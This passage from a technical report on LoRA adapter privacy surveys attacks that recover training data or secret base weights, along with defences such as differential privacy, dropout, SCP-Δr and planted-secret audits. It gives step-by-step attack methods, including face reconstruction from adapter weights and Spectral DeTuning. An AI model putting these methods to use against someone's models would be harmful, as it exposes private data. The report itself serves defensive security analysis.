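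The test was easier than a real theft in two ways. The method only had to pick the dataset's size from a short list, while a real training set could be any size. The attacker's adapters were also trained with nearly the same recipe as the target. A thief who doesn't know the learning rate or the number of training steps might mistake a long training run for a small dataset, because both can enlarge the weights. Even flipping some of the pictures during training cut accuracy in the middle range from 86 to 60 percent.

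Salama and colleagues tested only image adapters. Anyone adapting their method to text would first have to decide what to count, because the same data can be divided into 300 long memos or 30,000 short passages. If the text version worked, a rival could learn roughly how much the electrolyte project had written. A thief who was already extracting documents would also have some idea of how many were still missing.

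### Rebuilding private pictures

Yao (2024), in *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, used an adapter's weights to produce recognisable pictures of the person it had been trained to depict. Of these studies, this one comes closest to reading training data out of a file, but the attack also needs the base model.

An image model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the user's prompt. To teach the model a new face, the owner trains an adapter on three to six photographs and pairs them with a trigger word, often a meaningless string of letters. The face appears only if the prompt contains that word. Yao's attacker has the adapter but knows neither the word nor the photographs.

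The attacker gets around this with a second network, an encoder, which takes the adapter's matrices as input and outputs an embedding to use in place of the prompt. To train it, the attacker repeats the following steps:

1. Take public photographs of one person and train an adapter on them.
2. Feed the adapter's matrices to the encoder and obtain an embedding.
3. Run the image model with the adapter and this embedding, and measure how well it reconstructs the photographs from noisy copies.
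4. Adjust the encoder to improve the reconstruction.

Yao trained the encoder on 5,000 people and tested it on others. A face recognition program identified the right person in 99 percent of the reconstructions, the same rate as for pictures made with the real trigger word. Two earlier reconstruction methods reached at most about 3 percent. The information was spread widely through the file. An encoder given only one of the adapter's 128 matrices succeeded 1 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for an encoder given 32.

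The reconstructions show the right face but do not copy the original photographs. The attacker needs the adapter, the base model and similar public pictures to make them. Yao considers the last requirement realistic because an attacker can prepare several encoders, such as one for faces and one for nature, and try each in turn.

The method was not tested on text, and applying it directly to text would probably be less useful. The encoder mainly replaces a missing trigger word, but the electrolyte adapter has no trigger word. The laboratory trained it to respond to ordinary questions, so a thief who has the base model can ask it those questions directly. Each image adapter held one face, which a single embedding can represent. The electrolyte adapter may hold thousands of separate facts, and a thief would need many different prompts to extract them.

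### Finding public documents that have a similar effect

A thief who has both the adapter and the base model knows exactly how training changed the weights and can look for documents that would have caused the same change. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this, SELECT, which picks documents from a public collection.

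Attackers look for existing documents that match the weights because writing new ones to match is much harder. An attacker can improve a guessed image by changing its pixels slightly, but words can't be adjusted gradually. In federated learning, attackers have rebuilt short texts from the gradient of a single training step. But a finished adapter contains only the combined effect of hundreds or thousands of steps on different passages.

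SELECT works as follows:

1. Collect public documents. If the model was trained to classify text, use the fine-tuned model to label them.
2. Blend the base weights and the fine-tuned weights in several proportions, to imitate the stages of training.
3. For each document, calculate the direction in which training on it would push the weights at each stage.
4. Build up a selection one document at a time, always adding the one that best aligns the combined push with the change that really happened.

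Step 4 looks at the combined push because the documents that match best individually tend to resemble one another. On AG News, a collection of news articles on four subjects, picking the top individual matches gave a worse training set than picking documents at random.

To test the method, Morris and colleagues trained new models on the selected documents and compared them with models trained on random public documents and on the real data. SELECT and random choice each picked 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000:

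| Test | Random choice | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| DBpedia topics, accuracy | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 55% | 64% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B on web text, perplexity (lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

The weights clearly contain information about which documents would make good substitutes for the training data. SELECT found Wikipedia passages that taught a model nearly the same skill as the AG News articles, but the passages were not close copies of those articles. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the selected passages and the articles as 1.07 for SELECT and 1.11 for random choice. It fell to 0.685 when they swapped in real training articles.

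SELECT cannot recover an unknown private document because it can return only text already in the attacker's collection. For the electrolyte adapter, its best possible result would be a list of published papers that push the weights in a similar direction. The list might reveal the project's subject, and a rival could train a model on those papers that handles the general chemistry well. The list would not contain the unpublished concentration of the additive.

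The result changes if some of the real documents have leaked into the collection. As their share grew, the documents SELECT chose came closer to the original training set, and Morris and colleagues conclude that an attacker may be able to locate the real data this way. SELECT then works similarly to membership inference on a long list.

Morris and colleagues did not test adapters, and a thief would have to adjust their method. To save time, they calculated the push only for the model's last layer. If that means the layer that produces the token probabilities, an adapter like the laboratory's leaves it unchanged, so the thief would have to calculate the push for the layers that the adapter does change, which would take more computing time.

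### Estimating the mixture of subjects

A thief may first want to know roughly what the adapter covers. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of the training data came from each subject on a list. Like SELECT, it blends the two sets of weights. It creates 15 intermediate models and measures how strongly a text would push each one toward the fine-tuned weights, then averages these measurements over sample texts from each subject. Subjects that contributed more to the training data should have a stronger average push.

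The attacker can convert the averages into shares with a fixed formula or with a small network that has learned from other models with known mixtures. Huang and colleagues tested both on two small language models, BERT and GPT-2. They created 40 mixtures for each of four datasets and trained on 5,000 texts each time. These are the average errors per subject, in percentage points:

| Estimate | BERT | GPT-2 |
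|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Add up the results of membership inference | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP, trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The trained network was the most accurate on both models, but on GPT-2 it removed only about a third of the error from assuming equal shares. On BERT, the fixed formula did worse than membership inference. GPT-2 is closer in design to the laboratory's model, though far smaller, and Huang and colleagues leave open how WARP behaves on large language models. They also did not test adapters.

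WARP produces only a set of percentages, so it cannot reveal a sentence from any document. Its results also depend on the attacker's list of subjects. The shares always add up to 100 percent, so if batteries are not on the list, WARP will attribute the electrolyte notebooks to subjects that are. The experiments avoided this problem by taking the sample texts from the same source as the training data, which a thief usually could not do for private notebooks.

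A compartment adapter normally covers one project, so the mix of broad subjects in its training data may not reveal much. The mix of document types could reveal more, for instance if much of the data was legal correspondence. The thief would need labelled examples of each type, although public letters and code might be similar enough to use instead.

A thief with both the adapter and the base model can learn the adapter's subject more directly by asking the model about many fields with the adapter on and off. If the answers are vague, WARP's estimate might help by suggesting what to ask about in more detail.

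### If the base model is secret

Suppose the laboratory trained its own base model and has never released it. A thief who copies only the electrolyte adapter gets the matrices A and B for each layer. To use them, the thief must multiply A by the base model's internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers that the base computes from the text so far. Without the base, the thief cannot calculate that list for any question. The adapter file also lacks the layers that would turn the result into words.

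Without the base model, the thief cannot prompt the adapter, compare a candidate document's loss with and without it, or run SELECT or WARP. They can read the shapes of the weights, calculate their singular values and compare the file with other adapters. The laboratory shouldn't treat the theft as harmless, because the file may still contain secrets that the thief could read if they obtained the base model, even a year later.

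An adapter stores changes to one particular set of weights, so it may not help a thief who loads it onto a different, public model. A direction that represents a chemical property in one model may represent nothing useful in another, even if the matrices have the same shape. In *Cross-LoRA*, Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) simply resized an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B to fit Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy on two sets of science questions barely changed, from 68.4 to 68.2 percent and from 82.6 to 83.2 percent.

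#### Moving an adapter to another base

Researchers have developed ways to move adapters between models, mainly because companies replace their base models and may no longer have the data to retrain every adapter. These methods all rely on the original base in some way, so a thief without access to it could not use them to get around its secrecy.

Cross-LoRA finds the main directions in the weight matrices of both the old and the new base model. It then lines up the two sets of directions and uses that alignment to translate the adapter's change. This takes less than 20 minutes on one graphics card and requires no training data, but it requires the weights of both models. A thief who had the old base would not need to translate the adapter.

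The adapter also seems to lose much of what it learned when it is translated to a new base model. Xia and colleagues tested four target models on four sets of questions, and the translated adapter raised accuracy by more than 1 percent of its original value in only two of the 16 cases. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, an adapter trained directly on Llama 3.2 3B raised accuracy from 56.6 to 60.9 percent, while the translated one reached 56.7. The target models could already partly solve these public reasoning tests. A random password or an unpublished measurement would be a harder test, because the new base model could not supply any lost part.

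Two methods for image models have the same requirement. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes ProLoRA, which maps an adapter's effect from the old model's weights onto those of the new one. *LoRA-X* (2025) uses the strong similarity between corresponding layers in different versions of a model. It works with a special kind of adapter that stays within the base model's own directions, but a thief has to take the adapter as the laboratory trained it.

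Wang (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, instead trains a new adapter on synthetic data that resembles the original training data. According to Xia and colleagues, the old base model and its adapter together generate that data. Anyone who can generate this data can already run the adapted model and ask it for the secrets. The method matters more to the laboratory, because the synthetic data it generates when upgrading its base model may contain facts from the notebooks and will need the same protection.

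#### Private versions of public models

Many "private" base models may be public models that an organisation fine-tuned on general company documents before training its adapters on top. A thief could try one of these adapters on the original public model. The two models' layers would still be very similar, so the adapter might work quite well, though none of these studies measured how much of its private knowledge would survive.

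Before relying on the secrecy of its base model, the laboratory could test whether the electrolyte adapter works without it. Staff could load the adapter onto the public original, ask questions with secret answers, and compare the score with the one on the private base. If the two scores are close, keeping the base private adds little protection.

### If anyone can download the base model

If the base model is public, a thief needs to steal only the adapter. The thief can then download the base, load the adapter onto it and have a working copy of the laboratory's electrolyte assistant, which the laboratory cannot monitor or switch off.

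Deleting the base model's name from the adapter's metadata would only slow the thief down, perhaps by an afternoon. The shapes of the adapter's weight matrices narrow the choice to a few public models, and the thief can load the adapter onto each in turn. The right model should give fluent, specific answers about one field, while on the others the adapter should do little or make the text worse.

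A private base therefore gives real protection when a thief steals only the adapter, as long as the base is not a close relative of a public model and the thief cannot take it from the same server. But training a good base model costs far more than training adapters, and a laboratory may get better answers from a public model than from one it could afford to train itself. If an organisation uses a public base, a thief needs to steal only the adapter file.

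### Recovering a secret base from merged variants

An organisation with a private base model could also expose it by sharing models built on it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that an attacker can recover a base model's weights almost exactly from several variants that each have an adapter merged in. The attacker doesn't need training data, access to the separate adapters or the ability to run the models.

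Suppose that the laboratory gives each project a merged variant of its private base. For any one weight matrix, variant number i then contains

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the shared base matrix and Mᵢ is the change made by that project's adapter. One variant doesn't reveal how to split the sum, because the attacker could subtract any low-rank matrix and call the rest the base. Several variants narrow down the choice, since the attacker has to find a single W that leaves a low-rank remainder in every one of them.

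The algorithm, Spectral DeTuning, repeats two simple calculations:

1. Take the average of all the variants as a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract the estimate from each variant and keep only the r strongest terms of the singular value decomposition. These are the estimates of the adapters' changes.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its variant and average the results to get a better estimate of W.
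4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop improving.

Step 2 works because a LoRA adapter of rank r can't change a matrix in more than r independent directions. Anything left over after the r strongest terms must come from an error in the estimate of W, which the next average reduces. Horwitz and colleagues got faster and more accurate results by starting with a low rank and raising it whenever progress stalled.

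An attacker doesn't need to know the ranks in advance. Subtracting one variant from another cancels W and leaves the difference between their adapters, which has a rank no greater than the sum of their ranks. By comparing all the pairs, Horwitz and colleagues found the correct ranks in each of hundreds of combinations. The same subtraction exposes a variant that doesn't belong to the group, because its difference from the others has full rank.

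They measured how far the recovered weights were from the true base, and compared this with the distance between an ordinary variant and the base:

| Base model | Variants used | Typical error compared with an ordinary variant |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (image recognition) | 5 | About 470,000 times smaller |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generation) | 5 | About 280,000 times smaller |
| Mistral 7B, variants trained on example conversations | 12 | About 8,000 times smaller |
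| Mistral 7B, variants trained on human preferences | 8 | About 1.2 million times smaller |

The recovered Mistral models also gave answers very close in meaning to those of the original. The calculation treats each matrix separately, so an attacker can split the work across many machines. For Mistral 7B, it took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public website, so the attack does not depend on variants the researchers prepared.

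The laboratory's three projects would give an attacker only three variants, fewer than in any of these tests on language models. An organisation with a dozen projects would be within the range where the attack worked, and Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer variants. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and an organisation can't take back models it has already handed out.

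Anyone with a merged variant can run it and ask about that project's secrets. An attacker who also recovers the base model can subtract it from each variant to isolate what each project's training changed, which makes the strongest membership attacks possible. They can also load any adapter stolen separately onto the base, including one for a project whose merged variant never left the laboratory.

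This attack doesn't work on separately stored adapters. Every merged variant contains a full copy of W plus a small change, and the algorithm recovers W by removing the changes. An adapter file contains only the change, so the files contain no copy of W, however many a thief collects.

The base model influences an adapter's training, so the adapter's values may carry faint traces of it. But a rank-16 adapter has only one value for every 128 weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Even if each value revealed one base weight exactly, a thief would need at least 128 adapters to reconstruct the matrix. An organisation that wants to keep its base model secret should therefore distribute adapters as separate files and keep any merged variants on its own servers.

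## Which training choices reduce leakage, and what do they cost?

Training changes such as heavy dropout and adapting fewer layers make an adapter's training documents noticeably harder to detect, with little loss of accuracy. Differential privacy offers stronger protection, with a mathematical guarantee that holds even against a thief who has the adapter file, but it makes the adapter less useful. The guarantee also covers only information that appears in one record or a few, so it does not cover a finding that appears across dozens of documents, which is usually the secret the compartment is meant to protect.

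### Cleaning the data

The simplest measure is to delete passwords, phone numbers and names before training, because an adapter cannot store a string that isn't in its training data. This works for secrets the adapter doesn't need. The electrolyte project can delete every password from its scripts without losing any chemistry, but its adapter wouldn't be useful without the additive's concentration. Deletion software can also miss things, and the surrounding text may reveal what was deleted. Segal and colleagues cite earlier attacks that reconstructed removed details from context with high accuracy.

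Removing duplicates from the training data is promising, because Tan and colleagues and Bossy and colleagues both found that adapters store far more of a secret or record when the data repeats it. Neither group ran deduplication software on a real collection, but their results suggest that cutting a dozen copies of a password to one would help a great deal. Software that looks for identical passages will still miss a finding repeated in different words across twenty memos.

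### Changing the training settings

Making fewer passes over the data reduces leakage, possibly with no loss of performance. In tests by Ran and colleagues, attacks kept getting stronger after loss on new texts had reached its lowest point, so any pass beyond that point adds leakage and makes the adapter worse.

Larger batches also reduce leakage. Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024), in *SoK*, fine-tuned small text classifiers with batches of 16 to 256 texts, adjusting the learning rate to keep accuracy about the same. Membership attacks became less successful as the batches grew, probably because each update averages over more texts and so carries less detail about any one of them.

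Ran and colleagues tested four defences on Llama-2 7B adapters. Dropout switches off a random share of the adapter's inputs at each training step, which makes it harder to fit exact texts. Weight decay penalises large weights. They also tried leaving the adapter off the gate and up matrices in the MLP layers, and training with differential privacy. The table gives the AUC of the best attack on each dataset, and adds a test in which they stored the base model at 4-bit precision during training:

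| Training | AG News | OAsst | MedQA | Rise in loss on new texts (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (5% dropout, all layers) | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 | |
| 85% dropout | 0.686 | 0.663 | 0.736 | −0.002, 0.001, 0.005 |
| 95% dropout | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 | 0, 0.002, 0.009 |
| 99% dropout | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.602 | 0.010, 0.009, 0.020 |
| No gate or up matrices | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 | small, small, moderate |
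| 4-bit base model | 0.735 | 0.695 | 0.751 | 0.006, 0.013, 0.005 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0, 0.002, 0.003 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 | 0.125, 0.039, 0.140 |

Weight decay had no effect on leakage. Dropout of 95 percent cut the attack's advantage over guessing by more than half on the news articles, with almost no drawback. Leaving the gate and up matrices out of the adapter worked about as well, even though Ran and colleagues raised the rank elsewhere to keep the number of parameters roughly constant. This fits the finding that MLP adapters store more than attention adapters of the same size.

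The drop in performance may not be as small for a compartment adapter. Loss on new texts shows whether an adapter has learned a style or a task, but barely tests whether it has learned the private facts. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, depends most on knowledge, and both defences reduced performance more on that test. Before adopting 95 percent dropout, the laboratory should check that the adapter can still answer questions about the laboratory's notebooks.

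Shrinking the adapter can also reduce leakage. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) replaces LoRA's two matrices with a chain of smaller ones, with about a tenth as many parameters in total. This adapter leaked less than LoRA but was slightly less useful in ordinary training. Deleting weights after training works badly. When Amit and colleagues removed enough small weights from a fully fine-tuned classifier to bring the attack's AUC below 0.60, accuracy fell by more than 20 percent. Training with GRPO stored none of the planted secrets, but it would also fail to teach the adapter most of the project's findings.

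Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation Against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models*, trained image adapters against a simulated attacker. At each step, the attacker, a small network, learns to tell training pictures from others by their loss, and the adapter then learns to produce good pictures while making the attacker fail. Adding the two goals made training unstable and ruined the pictures. Dividing the training loss by a term that shrinks as the attacker improves worked much better and cut the attack's success from 82 to 52 percent, where guessing gives 50. The method is not guaranteed to stop attacks that use something other than the loss, and the experiments did not cover text.

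### How differential privacy works for adapters

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let M be the training method, including its random choices. For every set S of possible results, the method must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The number δ is a very small allowance for failure.

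Under differential privacy, a membership inference attack's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. At a 1 percent false positive rate, an attacker can find at most about 1.1 percent of the training records if ε is 0.1, 2.7 percent if it is 1, and 7.4 percent if it is 2. If ε is 8, the definition would allow an attack to find more than 99.9 percent. The guarantee is weak at that level, so an auditor has to measure any protection.

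Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, set out the usual training method, DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch in which every record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Calculate the gradient for each record separately. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, shrink it to that limit.
3. Average the gradients and add random noise, scaled to the limit. No record can now push the weights further than the limit, and the noise hides most of that push.
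4. Update the weights with the noisy average.

A calculation called the privacy accountant adds up how much of the privacy budget the training steps have used. Training has to stop when the budget runs out, so more steps require either more noise or a larger budget (ε).

With a full model, step 2 would require a separate gradient over 7 billion weights for each record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes DP-LoRA, which applies the clipping, noise and accounting only to the adapter. This would reduce the gradient for each record to 42 million weights.

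The guarantee applies to the trained weights, so, as Amit and colleagues point out, it holds against someone who has the file as well as someone who can only send queries. Methods that instead add noise to a model's answers give no protection once an attacker has the weights.

### What differential privacy costs

Ran and colleagues found that all fifteen attacks did little better than guessing against adapters trained with differential privacy. They still considered the method impractical. Even at ε = 10, the rise in loss corresponds to 4 to 15 percent higher perplexity, and training took 7 to 31 times as long.

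Differential privacy worsens perplexity much more in some experiments than in others. Jun and No trained very large adapters (rank 1,024) for a diffusion language model on scientific papers. Perplexity rose from 4.66 without differential privacy to 7.89 at ε = 10 and 18.67 at ε = 1. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, which used the same rank, lowering ε from 10 to 1 raised perplexity only from 12.74 to 13.18.

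Training with differential privacy would probably reduce performance more for a small compartment than for a large one. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe how Google trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with differential privacy. They found that performance depends mainly on the model's size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size, so private training needs much larger batches than usual. The electrolyte project has only 300 memos, so if each memo counts as one record, the noise in each training step can be averaged over at most 300 records.

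A loose privacy budget hurts performance less than a tight one and seems to protect just as well. On the news articles, the best attack by Ran and colleagues had an AUC of 0.539 at ε = 10 and 0.531 at ε = 0.1. Lu and colleagues also found that attacks on an adapter for a 1-billion-parameter model performed close to guessing at ε = 10.

### A stronger attack on private adapters

Marek and colleagues show that this reassurance depends on the attack. They adapted Pythia 1B with differential privacy and used the stronger of their two attacks, the one with a specially trained comparison model. They chose Pythia because its original training data is public, so they could compare private data that the base model had already seen, unseen data from the same sources, and data from elsewhere. These are the attack's AUCs against LoRA adapters:

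| Private data | Relation to the base model's training data | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, training part | Same texts | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Books, held-out part | Same source | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GitHub code | Same source | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Enron emails | Same source | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Chat dialogues | Different source | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
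| German Wikipedia | Different source and language | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

At ε = 8, the simpler attack, which uses only the base model for comparison, scored just 0.51 to 0.55 on the same adapters. Judged by that attack alone, a privacy budget of 8 would look as good as a much stricter one. Marek and colleagues recommend budgets below 0.1 for sensitive data.

The two sets of books leaked equally, so direct overlap with the base model's training data made no difference. Marek and colleagues conclude that similarity to that data raises the risk even without overlap. For adapters at ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.71 on data from the same sources and 0.64 on the rest.

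That evidence is weak for adapters. The chat dialogues leaked as much as the books, and at ε = 0.1 the order reversed because of the German articles. That privacy budget should in theory keep the AUC below about 0.53, so the German articles' score of 0.66 probably reflects chance or some other difference between the two groups of articles. The laboratory should still not assume that its emails and code are safer because they resemble public text.

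Training settings also affect leakage at a fixed privacy budget. In a separate search over settings, the attack reached an AUC of 0.77 against one adapter trained on the German articles at ε = 8, well above the 0.59 in the table. LoRA generally gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness. On GitHub code with differential privacy, the attack reached an AUC of 0.60 against an adapter and 0.83 against a fully fine-tuned model with the same perplexity.

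Marek and colleagues also planted secrets and tried to extract them. At ε = 0.1, the models ranked these secrets barely higher than chance. The LoRA adapters resisted this attack even without differential privacy, but the adapters that Segal and colleagues trained for 20 passes clearly did not.

### Two models and a provable bound on extraction

Segal and colleagues leave training unchanged and alter how the model selects tokens. Their method, SCP-Δr, trains two models on separate halves of the data. Only one model learns from the half that contains a given secret, so the method gives a token a high probability only if both models do.

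A simple way to combine two models is to take the lower of their probabilities for each token and rescale the results to add up to 1. This can still leak a secret that only one model has memorized. Suppose there are ten possible tokens. The model trained on the secret gives the correct token 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, while the other model gives all ten 0.1. The lower values are 0.1 for the secret token and 0.01 for each of the rest. After rescaling, the secret token gets 0.53 and each of the others gets about 0.05, even though the second model gave them all the same probability.

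SCP-Δr avoids this with relative probabilities. At each position, it works as follows:

1. Run both fine-tuned models and the base model on the text so far.
2. Divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, so that a spike at one token no longer pushes down all the others.
3. For each fine-tuned model, keep the ten tokens that contribute most to its difference from the base model. Set all the others to the base model's relative values.
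4. Take the lower of the two models' values for each token, rescale them and choose the next token.

In the example, using relative probabilities alone reduces the secret token's probability from 0.53 to 0.15. Step 3 removes thousands of small changes that fine-tuning makes to unlikely tokens. Segal and colleagues suspected that these changes barely improve the answers, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved when they removed the changes (45.83 against 45.75 percent).

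The proof limits how far the combined model can depart from either of its two parts. For 99 percent of the prompts in a test on mathematics abstracts, no token's relative probability exceeded its relative probability in either part by more than a factor of e^0.004, or about 0.4 percent. Segal and colleagues assume that at least one part was never trained on the secret or anything equivalent in meaning. If that holds, the combined model can reveal little more than that part would. The limit on extraction also depends on further factors, which they expect to be small for most prompts.

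In a test with names and 10-digit identity numbers, the attack recovered 9.79 digits on average from an unprotected adapter and 0.39 from the protected pair. Taking the lower of the raw probabilities left 2.6 digits exposed. With full fine-tuning, the method reduced the share of complete numbers recovered from 73 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

Training takes about as much compute as before, because each model trains on half the data. Generating each token takes three model runs, which one graphics card can do in parallel. The protected models predicted the next word of new texts slightly better than one unprotected model, but the unprotected model had trained on only half the data. A fairer comparison would use one model trained on all of it. SCP-Δr also discards useful facts that appear in only one half, because it cannot distinguish them from secrets.

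The guarantee covers only the combined model's answers, so it does not hold if the two adapters are stolen. A thief who has the files can load one adapter and ignore the combination rule. The figure of 9.79 digits comes from running one part alone in this way. An organisation that relies on SCP-Δr would need encryption or protected hardware to keep the adapters from a thief.

### Which secrets the guarantees cover

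Both kinds of guarantee protect information that is rare in the training data. VaultGemma's budget is 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to Sinha and McKenna, the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

A compartment's most valuable secret tends to appear in many documents. For example, the best concentration of an additive may appear in forty of a laboratory's memos, and the laboratory trains the adapter so that its chemists can ask for that number. A guarantee that hid the number from a thief who can run the adapter would also hide it from the chemists.

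Repeating a fact across memos weakens the differential privacy guarantee in proportion to the number of memos. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) explains that protecting s sentences together with a privacy budget of ε requires a budget of ε/s for each. If the laboratory trains with a budget of 2 per memo, a fact that appears in forty memos has an effective budget of 80, which gives no meaningful guarantee. Lowering it to 2 would require a budget of 0.05 per memo, and the adapter would probably learn little.

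An organisation can instead choose a larger unit to protect. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) treats everything one person has written as a single record, because people may type the same sensitive phrase many times. At the laboratory, this would protect a password that one chemist had pasted into a dozen scripts, but not the concentration, which several chemists have written down. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) raises the same problem for personal secrets. Several people may discuss one person's illness, so removing any single person's messages would not remove the secret, and it is hard to know in advance how many people share it.

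At the extreme, the laboratory could treat the whole compartment as one record. The guarantee would then cover every secret in the compartment, but the adapter would have to behave almost as if it had never trained on the project's data.

*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) protects marked strings instead of whole records. It guarantees that an attacker cannot tell whether training used the secret itself or a blank in its place. This suits passwords and names that software can find, but someone has to mark every secret. Marking the concentration would again keep it from the chemists.

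For the electrolyte project, a budget of about 1 per memo would work out as follows:

| Secret | Where it appears | Does the guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A remark about a colleague | One memo | Yes |
| Whether a supplier's report was in the data | One record | Yes |
| A password | Twelve scripts | Barely, unless the laboratory removes the copies |
| The result of one failed experiment | One memo | Yes, so the adapter won't learn it either |
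| The additive's best concentration | Forty memos | No |
| The fact that the project studies electrolytes | Almost everywhere | No |

These answers depend on what the laboratory counts as a record. A 10,000-word memo is about 13,000 tokens, or 13 sequences of the length VaultGemma used. If each sequence were a record, the privacy budget for the whole memo would be 13 times the budget for one sequence, and an attacker might again be able to tell that the memo was in the data.

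Differential privacy is still useful for a compartment, because much of the incidental material in notebooks is rare and the adapter doesn't need it. But it makes the facts that remain less reliable. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 percent for factual accuracy, while Gemma 3 1B averaged 50.4 percent. The two models also differ in design, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

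### Auditing an adapter with planted secrets

An organisation can measure leakage before deployment by adding fake secrets to the training data and then attacking its own adapter. Because the secrets are fake, staff can inspect them and repeat them as often as they like without exposing anyone.

Mitchell and colleagues worked out a procedure with a 12-billion-parameter model and Enron emails:

1. Ask a chat version of the base model to write texts in the style of the private data, with the randomness turned up so that the wording is unusual.
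2. Split the texts at random into two equal groups. Add one group to the training data, repeating it if needed, and keep the other as a control.
3. Train the adapter that will go into service, with the planted texts included. A separate test adapter might leak differently.
4. For each text, subtract the log-probability under the base model from that under the adapted model. Check how well this score separates the two groups.
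5. Give the model the first 50 tokens of each text and see whether it writes the next ten. Count the successes in the planted group and subtract those in the control group, which could only be guesses.

They summarise step 4 with a number called μ. When μ is 1, picking out the planted texts is as hard as telling which of two identical bell curves, set one standard deviation apart, a value came from. An attack with a μ of 1 finds about 9 percent of the planted texts at a 1 percent false positive rate, and an attack with a μ of 3 finds about 75 percent at the same rate.

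The planted texts have to be unusual enough to leave a trace but natural enough for a small adapter to learn. An adapter may fail to store random strings, and so pass the audit even though it stores real memos. The best degree of randomness rose with the adapter's rank and was lower for extraction than for membership inference.

A low audit result can also mean that the audit was too weak to detect leakage. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) used planted texts to estimate the privacy budget of a small model trained with differential privacy. The estimates were mostly meaningful for full fine-tuning, but not always for LoRA. The laboratory should therefore first run its audit on an adapter that it has deliberately overtrained.

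Mitchell and colleagues used 3,000 texts in each group, which may be too many for one project. At 60 tokens each, 3,000 texts would add 180,000 tokens to the electrolyte project's 4 million. Repeating each text ten times would bring the addition to 1.8 million, enough to change what the adapter learns. Using 300 texts per group would add little, but a 1 percent false positive rate would then depend on only three control texts.

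The laboratory should plant fake secrets in the training data that resemble the real ones it worries about, such as invented passwords in the usual format. It could plant some once, some four times and some sixteen times, and see how many repetitions it takes before the adapter leaks them. If a password leaks after four appearances, staff know how thoroughly they have to remove duplicates.

If the laboratory plans to share documents that the adapter has written, it should audit those too. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tune a second model on such documents and check whether it assigns higher probabilities to the planted texts than to the controls. This can detect traces spread thinly over thousands of documents, even when none contains a copied sentence.

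## How could an adapter be stolen, and does its small size matter?

An adapter usually exists in several copies, and a thief needs only the least protected one. Its small size matters most where an organisation relies on slow outgoing connections to protect its models, because a connection that would take years to transfer a large model can transfer an adapter in days. But the documents used to train the adapter may be even smaller, and a small file is also easier to encrypt and to keep off machines that don't need it.

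### Where the copies are

Between training and daily use, the laboratory's electrolyte adapter passes through most of these places:

| Place | What it holds | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training machine | The adapter, versions saved during training, and the training documents | Engineers who run training jobs, and any code inside the job |
| File storage | The finished adapter | Every person or program with permission to read that storage |
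| Model registry (a catalogue of trained models) | The adapter or a link to it | Staff who test and deploy models |
| Serving machine | A copy on disk, ready to load | System administrators and other software on the machine |
| GPU memory | The weights in use | The serving program and whoever controls the machine |
| Backups | Current and old versions | Backup administrators, sometimes at an outside company |
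| Laptops | Copies that staff made for testing | The owner, and anyone who steals or infects the laptop |

If the laboratory rents its machines, the cloud provider may be able to reach several of these copies too.

Many of these people have no right to read the electrolyte notebooks, so the adapter exposes the project's secrets to a second group. A chemist on the project gains little by stealing the adapter, because they can already open the notebooks. An administrator who looks after the server may never have seen the notebooks, but can copy the adapter and use it to get answers about them.

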